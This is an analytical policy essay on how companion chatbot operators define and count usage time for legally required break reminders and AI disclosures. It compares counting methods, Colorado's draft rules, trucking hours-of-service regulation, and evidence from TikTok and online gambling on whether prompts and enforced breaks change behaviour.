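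The table compares the draft with the choices described above.

| Operator's choice | Treatment in the August draft |
|---|---|
| Separate count for each chat or character | One interaction may span several threads and chatbot profiles |
| Very short idle timeout | Temporary pauses don't end an interaction, but the draft sets no maximum length for a pause |
| Foreground time only | Not addressed |
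| Leaving out voice | For minors, a product without a screen must play spoken disclaimers at reasonable intervals; no specific rule for voice in an app with a screen |
| Restart when the app reopens | Not addressed by name, but closing an app for a minute looks like a temporary pause |
| Separate count for each device | Not addressed by name, but the interaction is between a user and a service, whatever the device |
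| Not learning the user's age | The operator must estimate age and reassess it when new signs appear |

The first row matters most because it removes the easiest way to keep the count low. An operator could still point to the word "may" and argue that a chat about homework in the morning and a role-play at night are separate interactions. That argument seems reasonable, but it would be harder to make about two chats with the same companion ten seconds apart.

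The timeout is the main gap. A lunch break is surely a temporary pause, but the draft doesn't settle whether a night's sleep is. The word "regularly" adds doubt, because an operator might claim that its users don't regularly resume a conversation after half an hour away. A maximum pause in minutes would have been easier to apply.

For adults, the draft keeps the timing of disclosures from the bill as introduced, but lets an operator replace the notice due every three hours with one that stays on screen. The permanent notice's type must be at least as large as the largest text on the interface. Many designers would strongly dislike a notice that large, and an operator that chooses the timed notice to avoid it has a reason to keep the count low.

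The draft doesn't specify how many minutes may pass between spoken disclaimers to minors. The intervals must be reasonably calculated to keep the user aware that they are talking to an AI, and the department would consider whether the operator had tested users' understanding. An operator can't meet that standard just by defining "three hours" narrowly, but it also can't know in advance exactly which interval is enough.

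Two other provisions weaken the usual excuses for not keeping a total. The draft would, by default, stop a service from retaining information from a minor's earlier chats, but it allows the service to keep data for the minimum time needed to meet a legal or safety obligation. This exception makes the retention limit a weaker reason to start each chat's count from zero. The draft also treats rewards for a minor's session length or time on the platform as a possible violation, and a company that offers such rewards already has a way to measure that time.

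On age, the department would consider whether an operator ignored repeated talk of school or a direct statement that the user is a minor. It would also look at designs that nudge users towards a false age, such as a form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date. An inconclusive age check wouldn't entitle the operator to treat the user as an adult.

### How firmly will Colorado enforce its rules?

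The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and adopted final rules on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The August wording shows how the department approached the problem, but operators will have to follow the adopted version. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general still has to give a formal opinion on the rules, and the department then files them with the Secretary of State. They become final 20 days after publication. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI has delayed enforcement of the state's separate act on automated decisions, which the same rules cover. As the firm describes it, the court order applies to that act.

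With the October draft, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind the department later and comes with no examples. He asked for at least twelve months before the duties applied, or some other grace period. Failing that, he wanted companies to have a chance to correct violations, and penalties to target systemic or uncorrected failures instead of isolated errors.

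A narrow counter would be a systemic failure even under the Chamber's test, because it affects every user in the same way every day. It is harder to tell whether the failure is intentional. The operator certainly meant to write the rule, but it may have copied a 30-minute timeout from its analytics software without thinking about reminders. Its internal documents might show whether this happened.

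Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws. They suggested that regulators and courts in the other states could use Colorado's final rules to interpret similar wording, because those states lack comparable guidance. A New York court wouldn't have to follow Colorado's rules, but an operator that counts across threads in Colorado would find it awkward to argue in New York that doing so is impractical.

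### A clause against splitting

Such a rule can also forbid the splitting itself. The European Union's Digital Markets Act places special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. One test is whether a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company with 60 million could try to stay below this by dividing its service into two with 30 million each. Article 13 forbids companies to split services to get round the thresholds, whether by contractual, technical or any other means. It also allows the European Commission to designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the split.

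A chatbot law could adapt both parts. The first would forbid an operator to split a user's time by chat, character, device or mode of conversation to keep it below the reminder interval. The second would require the reminder when the combined time reaches the interval, whatever the operator's reason for splitting it.

The second part, adding the time together, would prevent most of the evasion without requiring proof of the operator's purpose. Every choice described above has an innocent explanation, so a ban that depended on purpose would lead to long arguments about motive. The ban on purposeful splitting would still be useful against tricks that legislators hadn't thought of, such as automatically moving each user to a new thread after two hours and fifty minutes.

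The comparison with the Digital Markets Act is limited because the Commission can spend months examining a company's figures before deciding whether it is a gatekeeper, while a chatbot's software has to check thousands of times a minute whether a reminder is due. The operator therefore needs a rule it can program. The clause would need to set a maximum pause, for instance by treating any gap of less than an hour as part of the same use. It would also need to specify which of an operator's products count together. A student who writes code with a company's programming tool all afternoon and then chats to its companion app for ten minutes probably shouldn't get a reminder that they have been talking to their companion for three hours.

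### What an auditor needs

An auditor would start with the written definition of the count. It should state the unit, threshold, reset condition and scope, and how the software treats pauses, voice conversations and time in the background. If the company keeps adjusting the reminder, the auditor also needs every earlier version with its dates, since a reminder missing in March may have been due under February's rule. Notes on why the company changed a setting would help the auditor distinguish an engineering decision from an attempt to keep reminders rare.

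The auditor also needs logs. For each message, they should show the time, whether it was typed or spoken, and codes for the account, chat and device. They should also list every reminder and every reset of the counter, with the cause of the reset and the total just before it. The auditor doesn't need to read the messages, but a record of when a person talks to a companion at night is still sensitive, so a random sample of accounts with the names removed would be better than a copy of everything.

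With these logs, an auditor can apply a different counting rule to the same usage. Suppose the operator's rule produced 10 reminders per thousand hours, and a count for the whole account would have produced 40. The difference comes from the definition, because both calculations cover the same users and habits. The figure of 40 is slightly too high if some people would have stopped after the first extra reminder and never reached the next.

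The number of reminders per thousand hours means little by itself. A reminder that recurs every three hours can fire at most 333 times in a thousand hours, and only if people chat without a break. On a service where most visits last ten minutes, the rate would be close to zero even if the operator counted time honestly. The auditor should therefore also find out how many people used the service for three hours or more and got no reminder.

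The total hours should also be defined, so that an operator can't improve its reported rate by leaving the same use out of both the reminder count and the hours. For example, a service might have 1,000 hours of typed chat, 1,000 hours of voice and 20 reminders, all in typed chats because the counter ignores voice. If the operator also leaves voice out of the total hours, it can report 20 reminders per thousand hours, when the true figure is 10.

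Colorado's draft has a related weakness in its annual reporting. Operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, alongside the total number of conversations. If users spread the same talk over twice as many chats, the referral rate per conversation halves although nobody's risk has changed. Referrals per hour of use would be a steadier measure.

The draft doesn't require operators to report how often their timed disclosures appear, but the act lets the attorney general add any metrics needed to determine whether safeguards work. Those could include one for reminders if a timed disclosure counts as a safeguard. The department could also demand records or a demonstration to verify anything in a report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. To test a timer, an official could simply open a test account, chat for three hours across several threads on a phone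 and a laptop, and see whether the notice appears.

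## Which ways of counting resist which kinds of evasion?

A running total of time across the whole account that resets only after a long break resists evasion through new chats, short pauses and changes of device. It misses time spent on a second account, and someone who waits long enough between messages may add little to the total. Safeguards that keep no total, such as a notice that stays on screen, avoid both problems but treat ten minutes of chat the same as six hours.

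### One evening under seven counters

Suppose an operator shows a reminder at every 180 active minutes. A user who hasn't chatted for two days then spends an evening like this:

| Time | Account | Chat | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00–19:40 | 1 | A | 100 |
| 20:00–21:50 | 1 | B | 110 |
| 22:30–23:30 | 1 | B, on a second device | 60 |
| 23:30–01:10 | 2 | C | 100 |

The user chats for 370 minutes over a little more than seven hours and gets two, one or no reminders, depending on the counter. The sessions in the next table all belong to one account.

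| Counter | Highest total (min) | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Per chat | 170 | None |
| Per session, 15-minute idle timeout | 110 | None |
| Per session, 30-minute idle timeout | 210 | 21:20 |
| Per account, calendar day | 270 | 21:20 |
| Per account, rolling 24 hours | 270 | 21:20 |
| Per person, calendar day | 300 | 21:20 |
| Per person, rolling 24 hours | 370 | 21:20 and 01:00 |

With the per-chat counter, chat B comes closest to triggering a reminder but ends ten minutes short, even counting the time on the second device. The two session counters differ because the 20-minute break at 19:40 ends the session under a 15-minute timeout but not under a 30-minute one. With the longer timeout, the 100 minutes from chat A carry over, so the count reaches 180 after 80 minutes of chat B. The 40-minute break at 21:50 then ends that session too.

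The daily total for the account also produces one reminder, but neither break resets it, so it stands at 270 minutes when the user leaves account 1. Another 90 minutes there before midnight would have triggered a second reminder. Counting by person adds the 30 minutes of chat C before midnight, for a total of 300 minutes. The count then resets to zero, and the last 70 minutes count toward the next day.

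The user gets a second reminder that evening only if the operator links the two accounts and also uses a count that continues past midnight, such as a rolling window. An operator that collected identity documents to link accounts but kept the midnight reset would have reduced users' privacy without producing the extra reminder that evening. Moving the daily reset to 04:00 would affect privacy much less, and if the user had stayed on account 1 all night, that change alone would have produced the reminder at 01:00.

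If the user repeats the same schedule every evening, software that sends a reminder only when a rolling total crosses 180 or 360 minutes would do so on the first evening and never afterwards. From the second evening, each new minute enters the window just as the same minute from the day before drops out, so the total stays at 370. The operator can avoid this by not counting minutes that an earlier reminder covered. Ten minutes then remain from the first night, and the second night's reminders come at 21:10 and 00:50. A hard limit is simpler, because the software can block use whenever the total is at or above the limit.

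### Safeguards against evasions

The next table covers safeguards meant to protect the person, such as a break reminder, and not those meant to keep a model on track in one long chat. Sessions and totals are counted per account, and time counters exclude gaps of more than five minutes between messages. "Holds" means the safeguard still works, "fails" means the evasion defeats it, and "partly" means the result depends on a detail of the design.

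| Safeguard | New chat | Pausing | Message spacing | Second account | Second device | Another service | Narrow definition by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per chat | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Messages per chat | Fails | Partly | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Session with idle timeout | Holds | Partly | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
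| Daily total | Holds | Partly | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Partly |
| Rolling total | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Partly |
| Fixed hours of the day | Holds | Holds | Holds | Partly | Partly | Partly | Holds |
| Persistent notice | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Partly | Partly |
| Trigger based on what the user says | Partly | Holds | Holds | Partly | Holds | Partly | Fails |

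Both per-chat counters fail in the last column because counting by chat is already a narrow definition when the safeguard is meant to track a person across chats. They resist pausing only if a chat's count never expires. As the $T/(T+g)$ calculation showed, a session counter's resistance to pausing depends on the timeout, which the operator chooses. A daily total keeps its count through a pause for dinner but resets if the pause lasts until midnight.

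Daily and rolling totals don't depend on a timeout that the operator could shorten, but the operator can still leave voice conversations or background time out of the count. Fixed hours are much harder to define narrowly, because 22:00 is the same time however the operator counts use.

The entries for a second device assume that the operator stores the count with the account, not on the phone. Changing the device's time zone can defeat fixed hours, as happened with ChatGPT's Quiet Hours. Fixed hours still apply on a second account if they cover everyone, but not if they cover only minors and the second account has an adult's birth date.

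Users can evade any safeguard that relies on a running total by switching to another company's service. The last three safeguards in the table don't keep a total, so they work as soon as the user arrives, if the other company has them too.

Starting a new chat does little to evade a trigger based on what the user says when the user plainly states suicidal intent, since the software can react to that statement in any chat. But it can't combine hints spread over several chats unless information carries over between them. Some laws also require a second step that depends on remembering the first. Morrison Foerster reports that Connecticut requires operators to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis resources and, if such statements continue after the first referral, to mental health services in line with clinical best practice. Oregon requires "additional intervention" when the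 distress continues, without defining it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. An operator can't tell that distress has continued if each new chat erases the record of the first referral.

The trigger fails in the last column because the operator also decides how strong a signal must be to prompt a referral. A user who gets no referral can't tell whether the software missed the statement or classified it as too weak.

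### What each unit misses

A limit on the number of messages lets people say more by writing longer messages. Under a limit of 40 messages, someone who writes 20 words at a time can send 800 words, while someone who writes 300 at a time can send 12,000. The limit most restricts people who talk to the chatbot by voice, since they tend to speak in many short turns. Counting words instead would remove the advantage of long messages but would penalise a student who pastes in a long article and asks one question about it.

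Counting time has the opposite weakness, because a user who is writing a careful message can look absent. The app can distinguish the two by recording that the user is typing, without recording what they type.

The weak point of counting by session is deciding what interrupts a session. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it's unclear under California's law whether even a bathroom break of several minutes resets the count.

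Counting by calendar day suits people who sleep at night and stop before midnight. But it splits a night-shift worker's waking hours between two days, and it resets the limit at midnight, just when someone still chatting might most need to stop. A rolling total avoids these problems, but users may find it hard to predict when they will have more time.

Fixed hours apply regardless of how much anyone uses the chatbot. A ban from 22:00 to 06:00 lets one teenager chat without limit for the other 16 hours, and blocks another who has used the service for only five minutes that day.

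After a few days, users probably stop noticing a persistent notice that they are talking to an AI. Connecticut's legislators allowed such a notice for companion chatbots but required a warning that is much harder to overlook for social media. Morrison Foerster reports that, on a minor's first visit each day, a health warning must fill at least 75 percent of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and the user can't skip it. A persistent notice also can't replace a break reminder, because its wording is the same after ten minutes as after six hours.

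A trigger based on words misses people who don't use those words, such as someone who depends heavily on a companion chatbot but talks to it only about football. The trigger can also flag the wrong people. Washington's law covers eating disorders, for example, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that operators may struggle to distinguish harmful content from ordinary nutrition advice and may restrict too much as a result.

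### Four counts for truck drivers

The United States has dealt with a similar counting problem for truck drivers for decades. Tired drivers are dangerous, but they or their employers may gain from a longer day, and no single total covers all the ways to become tired. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates the industry, therefore uses several counts at once. The table lists the main ones for drivers who carry goods, from FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*.

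| What counts | Limit | Effect of an ordinary break | What resets or reduces the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving since the last long rest | 11 hours | Stops the clock | 10 consecutive hours off duty |
| All time since coming on duty | No driving after the 14th hour | None | 10 consecutive hours off duty |
| Driving since the last break | 8 hours | Resets the count if it lasts 30 minutes | 30 consecutive minutes without driving |
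| Work over several days | 60 hours in 7 days, or 70 in 8 | Off-duty time doesn't count | Older days drop out, or 34 consecutive hours off duty |

The 14-hour window matters most against evasion by pausing. A truck driver who starts at 06:00 and takes four hours off in the afternoon must still stop driving by 20:00. Under FMCSA's rule for bus drivers, they may not drive after 15 hours on duty, but off-duty time doesn't count, so the same break moves the latest driving time from 21:00 to 01:00. Truck drivers once had a similar rule, which allowed ten hours of driving within 15 hours of duty and let drivers log on and off duty at will, according to the trade magazine Work Truck.

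FMCSA explained in *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2011) that the 14-hour window and the longer daily rest reduced the risk of driving long after the start of the working day. These rules also moved drivers towards a 24-hour cycle, so their sleep shifted less from one day to the next.

A chatbot operator could copy the truck driver's window, but it would fit badly. A driver's working day starts when they come on duty, but a chatbot user's first message may not start a long stretch of use. Someone might ask about the weather at breakfast and not return until dinner, and a clock that ran all day would trigger a break reminder after two messages. The daily rest is easier to copy.

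### A reset that raised the limit

The 34-hour restart shows how a reset condition can loosen a limit that looks fixed. The limit was 70 hours of work in eight days, but FMCSA calculated that unlimited restarts let drivers average 82 hours a week. For example, a driver who works five 14-hour shifts with ten hours off between them does 70 hours of work in 110 hours. A 34-hour restart then brings the cycle to 144 hours, or six days, so the driver averages about 82 hours of work a week.

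The 2011 rule limited drivers to one restart every 168 hours, which cut the maximum average to 70 hours a week. It also required each restart to include two periods from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. Congress suspended both restrictions in 2014 and ordered a study of drivers at work. According to the Federal Register's *Hours of Service of Drivers-Restart Provisions* (2019), the study found no statistically significant benefits. The restrictions lapsed, and FMCSA deleted them from its regulations in 2019.

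This doesn't prove that the restrictions were useless, because Congress had put the burden of proof on them and eventually required a significant improvement in every outcome it listed, including safety, fatigue, health and work schedules. FMCSA had also expected the 2011 changes to affect only the small minority of drivers who regularly worked the longest hours. But the result suggests that a stricter reset condition won't necessarily make people safer just because it makes the total more accurate.

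FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2025) proposes a trial in which drivers could pause the 14-hour clock once per shift, for between 30 minutes and three hours. The agency dropped a similar pause from its 2020 rules after many commenters predicted that haulage companies and their customers would press drivers to use it for the companies' benefit. For instance, a warehouse could take longer to unload a truck if the delay no longer counted towards the driver's 14 hours.

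The trial would count even on-duty waiting at a loading dock as a pause, but that time would still count towards the 60- or 70-hour limit, so one counter would include time that another left out. FMCSA (2026) reports that nine drivers took part in a preliminary test between May and July 2026 and that the full trial, with 256 drivers, should begin in 2027.

### Electronic logs and what drivers did next

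Using four counts helps little if drivers can falsify the record. From 18 December 2017, FMCSA required nearly all truck drivers to replace paper logbooks with electronic logging devices, which are harder to manipulate. In 2015, the Department of Transportation estimated that the change would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Many of the largest haulage companies had installed the monitoring devices years earlier, so the researchers used eight of them as a control group for the smaller companies that the federal mandate affected most.

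After the change, drivers complied with the hours rules much more often, and companies with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations. But those companies had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Their crashes didn't fall and may have risen.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier MHL News article by the three researchers, reports that inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the requirement, 8.0 percent while enforcement was light and 6.0 percent after strict enforcement began in April 2018. The rate then levelled off. The researchers suspect that some drivers kept taking the risk because inspections were rare.

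Between similar months of 2017 and 2018, the owner-operators' weekly accidents rose by 11.6 percent, while those of large companies fell slightly, possibly by chance. More freight or more small companies on the road could explain a rise in raw counts. The researchers allowed for both and still found no improvement among small companies relative to large ones, though they were less sure that accidents had increased.

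They attribute the unsafe driving to how drivers are paid. Most are paid by output, so a driver who can no longer work extra hours has a reason to go faster. They call this offense displacement, a criminology term for wrongdoing that shifts from a monitored behaviour to an unmonitored one. Balthrop went further in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, saying that the unsafe driving had probably caused an increase in accidents. The evidence that accidents didn't fall is stronger than the evidence that they rose. Elking (2022) compared deaths before and after the requirement and also found that it had failed to reduce them.

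The data in the first study end less than nine months after the requirement began, too early to tell whether drivers later settled into safer habits. But they do separate whether people stay within a counted limit from whether the harm it is meant to reduce falls, which are easy to confuse.

The comparison with chatbots is loose, because nobody pays users by the message and a teenager who types faster to fit more into two hours isn't endangering anyone. A closer parallel to speeding would be a teenager who leaves a service with a two-hour limit and crisis referrals for one with neither.

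Electronic logs also didn't prevent evasion through extra accounts. In December 2022, a truck hit a slow-moving bus near Williamsburg, Virginia, and three people on the bus died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the truck driver was exhausted from driving too long. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus*, his employer, Triton Logistics, had created fictitious driver accounts in its logging system so that drivers could exceed the legal hours. The four limits applied to each account separately, so none of them covered all the hours of a driver who used more than one.

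In this case, the company created the extra accounts. The NTSB recommended that the logging systems keep an audit log of logins, licence numbers and changes to the list of drivers, with the time of each entry and who made it. An outside auditor of a chatbot operator would need the same kind of record if the operator could move a user's time from one account or identifier to another.

### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

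Break reminders probably work best when they count active time across the whole account and reset only after a minimum rest. Starting a new chat or passing midnight doesn't reset the count, and short breaks only pause it. The user has to spend several hours away from the chatbot to restart it.

A ten-hour rest, the figure used for truck drivers, is too long for someone who chats until 23:30 and asks about the weather at 07:00. Their longest gap is seven and a half hours, so their count would carry over from day to day, and an hour of chatting a day would trigger a three-hour reminder on the third day. A six-hour rest would let the count reset overnight for most people.

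A user who wakes at 03:00 and sends one message could still break up an otherwise restful night. FMCSA allows for interrupted rest by letting drivers split their ten hours into two periods, provided that one includes at least seven hours in the truck's sleeping compartment and the other lasts at least two. A chatbot operator could ignore a single message in the middle of a long gap.

Three additions would cover most of what this count misses.

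If the software counts five minutes for every gap between messages longer than five minutes, instead of ignoring the gap, a user can't keep the count at zero by writing every six minutes. Someone who writes once an hour adds only five minutes each time and is unlikely to get a reminder, which seems right for a person who spends most of that hour on something else.

Counting an account's total messages would be a useful backup to counting active time. Long messages keep the total low, but writing them adds active time if the app records typing. Rapid short messages add little active time but raise the total. Pasting text avoids both limits, since a user can send thousands of words in one message within seconds.

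A total over several days would catch steady heavy use. Someone who chats for two hours every evening never reaches three hours between rests, but a weekly threshold of 12 hours would apply at the end of the sixth evening. A night's sleep should reset the daily count but not the weekly one. Otherwise the weekly total would have the same weakness as the 34-hour restart, and a much shorter rest would be enough to clear it. Reaching the weekly threshold should probably produce a different message, since advice to take a short break doesn't address a habit that has lasted all week.

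The third addition is a reminder at a fixed hour, which can reach a second account without linking it to the first. In the example evening, a count that resets after six hours' rest would produce a reminder on account 1 at 21:20, but none on account 2, where the user chats for only 100 minutes. If the operator also showed a short message at 00:30 to anyone still chatting, the user would get a second reminder during chat C. Night-shift workers would need a way to move the hour. Letting adults do this seems harmless, but for a minor, a parent should control the setting.

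From the first message, a persistent notice can tell users on every account and device that the chatbot is an AI, without relying on any of these counts. The timed reminder can then interrupt users who have stopped paying attention to the notice. The reminder can also be more useful if it gives the total so far, for instance that the user has been chatting for three hours since the afternoon.

Crisis referrals should also work independently of the timers, because a person can express suicidal thoughts in the second minute of a chat, and a safeguard that waits until the 180th is too late. The referral trigger needs some memory between chats so that a repeated statement leads to the second step that Connecticut and Oregon require. Timers can still help users who never mention their distress, since the count rises regardless of what they say.

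Daily and weekly totals still don't include time spent on another company's chatbot. Switching companies doesn't evade the persistent notice or the crisis trigger if both companies provide them, which is a reason for legislators to require those two safeguards of every service they cover, even if they let operators choose how to count time.

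## When is evasion worth preventing?

Preventing evasion can do no more good than the safeguard does when users don't evade it. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a timed break reminder in a chatbot, so the evidence comes from other chatbot messages and from older products. It suggests that dismissible messages change behaviour very little and that enforced breaks change it more, at least while they continue.

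### Do messages change what chatbot users do?

The closest trial of a "not human" notice is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which 1,500 UK adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a label marking the content as AI-generated, on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade them.

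Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. People had noticed the label, since 97.8 percent of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

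Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points, so a notice can have an effect when it tells people something new. Someone in a long conversation knows they are talking to a chatbot but may not know they have been doing so for three hours. The trial doesn't show whether telling them the time spent would make them stop. Its conversations lasted six turns at most, and people who learned the chatbot's purpose wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label.

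Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that flags problems such as flattery and overconfidence in a chatbot's replies. The extension recorded the chats of 45 frequent users for one week without showing any flags, then showed them for a second week. Nearly all the users reported becoming more aware of AI's risks, but this didn't necessarily change their behaviour discernibly. They could earn up to $40 extra for rating flags, so they probably paid more attention than ordinary users would. But with so few people and no separate control group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

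OpenAI reports that nearly half of teenagers' chats with a break reminder ended or paused within five minutes. That sounds more encouraging, but the figure has no comparison group.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

When TikTok tested a default prompt at 60 minutes of daily use, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to a Kentucky lawsuit described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. This 1.4 percent drop left average use 47 minutes above the threshold.

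The lawsuit alleges that TikTok's first measure of the prompt's success was public trust in the platform through media coverage, and that less screen time wasn't among its measures. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) attributes the same aim to the company's internal documents. TikTok had allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt reduced use by more than 10 percent. The measured drop was about 1.4 percent. These are one side's allegations, and a company that wanted the prompt to reduce use might have designed a better one.

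The figures still suggest that preventing evasion may achieve little. If teenagers had avoided one in ten prompts, and every prompt was equally effective when it appeared, making the missing prompts appear would increase the average reduction from 1.5 minutes a day to about 1.7, a gain of about ten seconds. The actual gain may be even smaller, since people who go out of their way to avoid a prompt are probably the least likely to heed it. But an average could hide a larger effect on a few very heavy users.

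### Enforced breaks in online gambling

Gambling researchers have studied pop-up messages for much longer. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of research published from 2001 to 2020, found that 41 of 53 studies of product features examined pop-up messages. The wording seems to matter. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which asking players whether they knew how long they had been playing affected their thoughts and later play more than giving them information did.

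The best evidence on enforced breaks comes from Norsk Tipping, Norway's national gambling operator, which stopped players for 90 seconds after about an hour of continuous gambling. For about a month in 2020, researchers randomly assigned some players to breaks of five or 15 minutes instead. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) measured how long players waited before gambling again, using the 12,510 who had received breaks both before and during the experiment.

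The 15-minute break increased the voluntary wait that followed it by 1,863 percent among "hurried" players, those who had previously returned soonest, and by 966 percent among the rest. These percentages are so large because the original waits were very short. The median had been 0.17 minutes, or about ten seconds, for hurried players and 1.4 minutes for the others. If the increases applied to those medians, hurried players would wait a little over three minutes after the required 15-minute break, and the others would wait about 15 minutes.

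Most of the effect disappeared when Norsk Tipping restored the 90-second break. Only players who had received more than nine 15-minute breaks still waited significantly longer, by 60 to 66 percent. About 97 percent of players in every group were still gambling with Norsk Tipping after the experiment. The longer breaks don't seem to have made players leave, although some may have used another company's site while they waited.

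Earlier studies suggested that breaks might make gambling worse. A laboratory experiment with 141 students found that longer breaks increased cravings, and a study of Norwegian players found higher stakes after a break. But the Norwegian study compared players who reached the break with players who had stopped on their own, so the first group may already have been heavier gamblers. The first report on the 2020 experiment, *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, found no increase in wagering after longer breaks.

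These effects may differ in size for chatbots, whose users aren't placing hundreds of bets an hour. Norsk Tipping also requires a personal account, so players couldn't restart the count as easily as many chatbot users can. But the experiment suggests that a limit that stops people has a larger effect than a pop-up they can close with one tap, so more of an effect is lost when people evade it.

Chatbot break reminders could easily include a logout button. Adding one to the 90-second break made players more likely to respond to the message, and those who logged out generally stayed away longest, though they may have been ready to stop anyway. ChatGPT's break reminder, by contrast, has a button to keep chatting.

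### Can a reminder do harm?

Reminders might do some people more harm than good. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued this in a February 2026 opinion paper. They think telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel even more alone, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

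They also argue that the usual reason for these reminders is mistaken, because people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. In the most extreme cases, Campos-Castillo warns, someone who learns that a chatbot companion can't be reached in this reality might think about leaving this reality to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed a similar wish in a final message.

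The evidence is strongest for the claim that people already know they are talking to an AI. The UK trial is consistent with this. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reviews research on relationships with chatbots and describes a "dual consciousness" in which users feel connected to a chatbot while knowing it can't truly care for them. One Replika user wrote, "I know in the back of my head that she's an AI".

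The claim that reminders strengthen attachment is less certain. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human, hearing it again may not make them confide more. But a reminder could still hurt by drawing someone's attention to a painful fact. The warning about suicide is based on a plausible mechanism and a wish expressed in one message, neither of which shows that a reminder caused the death. Michigan State University (2026) reports that both researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

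This objection mostly concerns the words "not human". A message saying that someone has been chatting for three hours and might want some sleep is less hurtful. For minors, California requires both messages in the same notification, so an operator there can't send one without the other. In the New York example, counting the whole day as one interaction increased the number of "not human" notices from one to five. A user who finds those notices upsetting would therefore get four more of them.

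### Does a long evening mean harm?

Even a harmless reminder does little good if it reaches people who don't need it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) points out that heavy chatbot use can still be purposeful and controlled. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) therefore defines overreliance by qualities such as compulsive or exclusive use. It argues that a definition based on intensity alone would require deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

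According to *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), how often young adults use a chatbot and how their use changes over time may be better signs of dependence than session length. A three-hour counter that resets every night measures neither. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users over time and found that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being. This pattern spans months, and a survey can't rule out other causes.

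The four-week experiment with 981 ChatGPT users also doesn't settle whether cutting chat time would help, because the researchers didn't assign participants to chat more or less. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects from the conditions they did assign.

### An adult opens a new chat at 2 a.m.

Suppose a lonely adult has been talking to a companion chatbot since 11 p.m. At 2 a.m., they open a new chat to avoid the three-hour reminder they know is about to appear. Should the operator have built a timer that keeps counting across chats?

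A well-known argument for letting users evade safeguards comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that a person's own good isn't enough to justify compelling them. Mill's example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

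The adult at 2 a.m. already knows what the reminder would contain. They may also have good reasons to carry on, since the alternative may be lying awake alone. One person quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) cried while talking to an AI character during a depressive moment and found a comfort they "couldn't get elsewhere". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which companions relieved momentary loneliness about as well as talking to another person.

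Mill made an exception for children and for people too excited or absorbed to reflect. A tired person three hours into an emotional conversation might qualify. The chatbot may also have helped keep them talking. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every turn with another question. One user told his companion that her words had made him feel better, which could have been a natural place to stop, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling and offered to keep sweet-talking him.

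Some people also come to depend on a chatbot without deciding to. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that people turn to AI for emotional support only by deliberate choice.

These are serious doubts about how free the choice is. But someone who watches the clock and opens a new chat just before a reminder is still capable of planning. If the companion keeps them talking by constantly asking questions, the operator should stop those questions before it builds a better timer.

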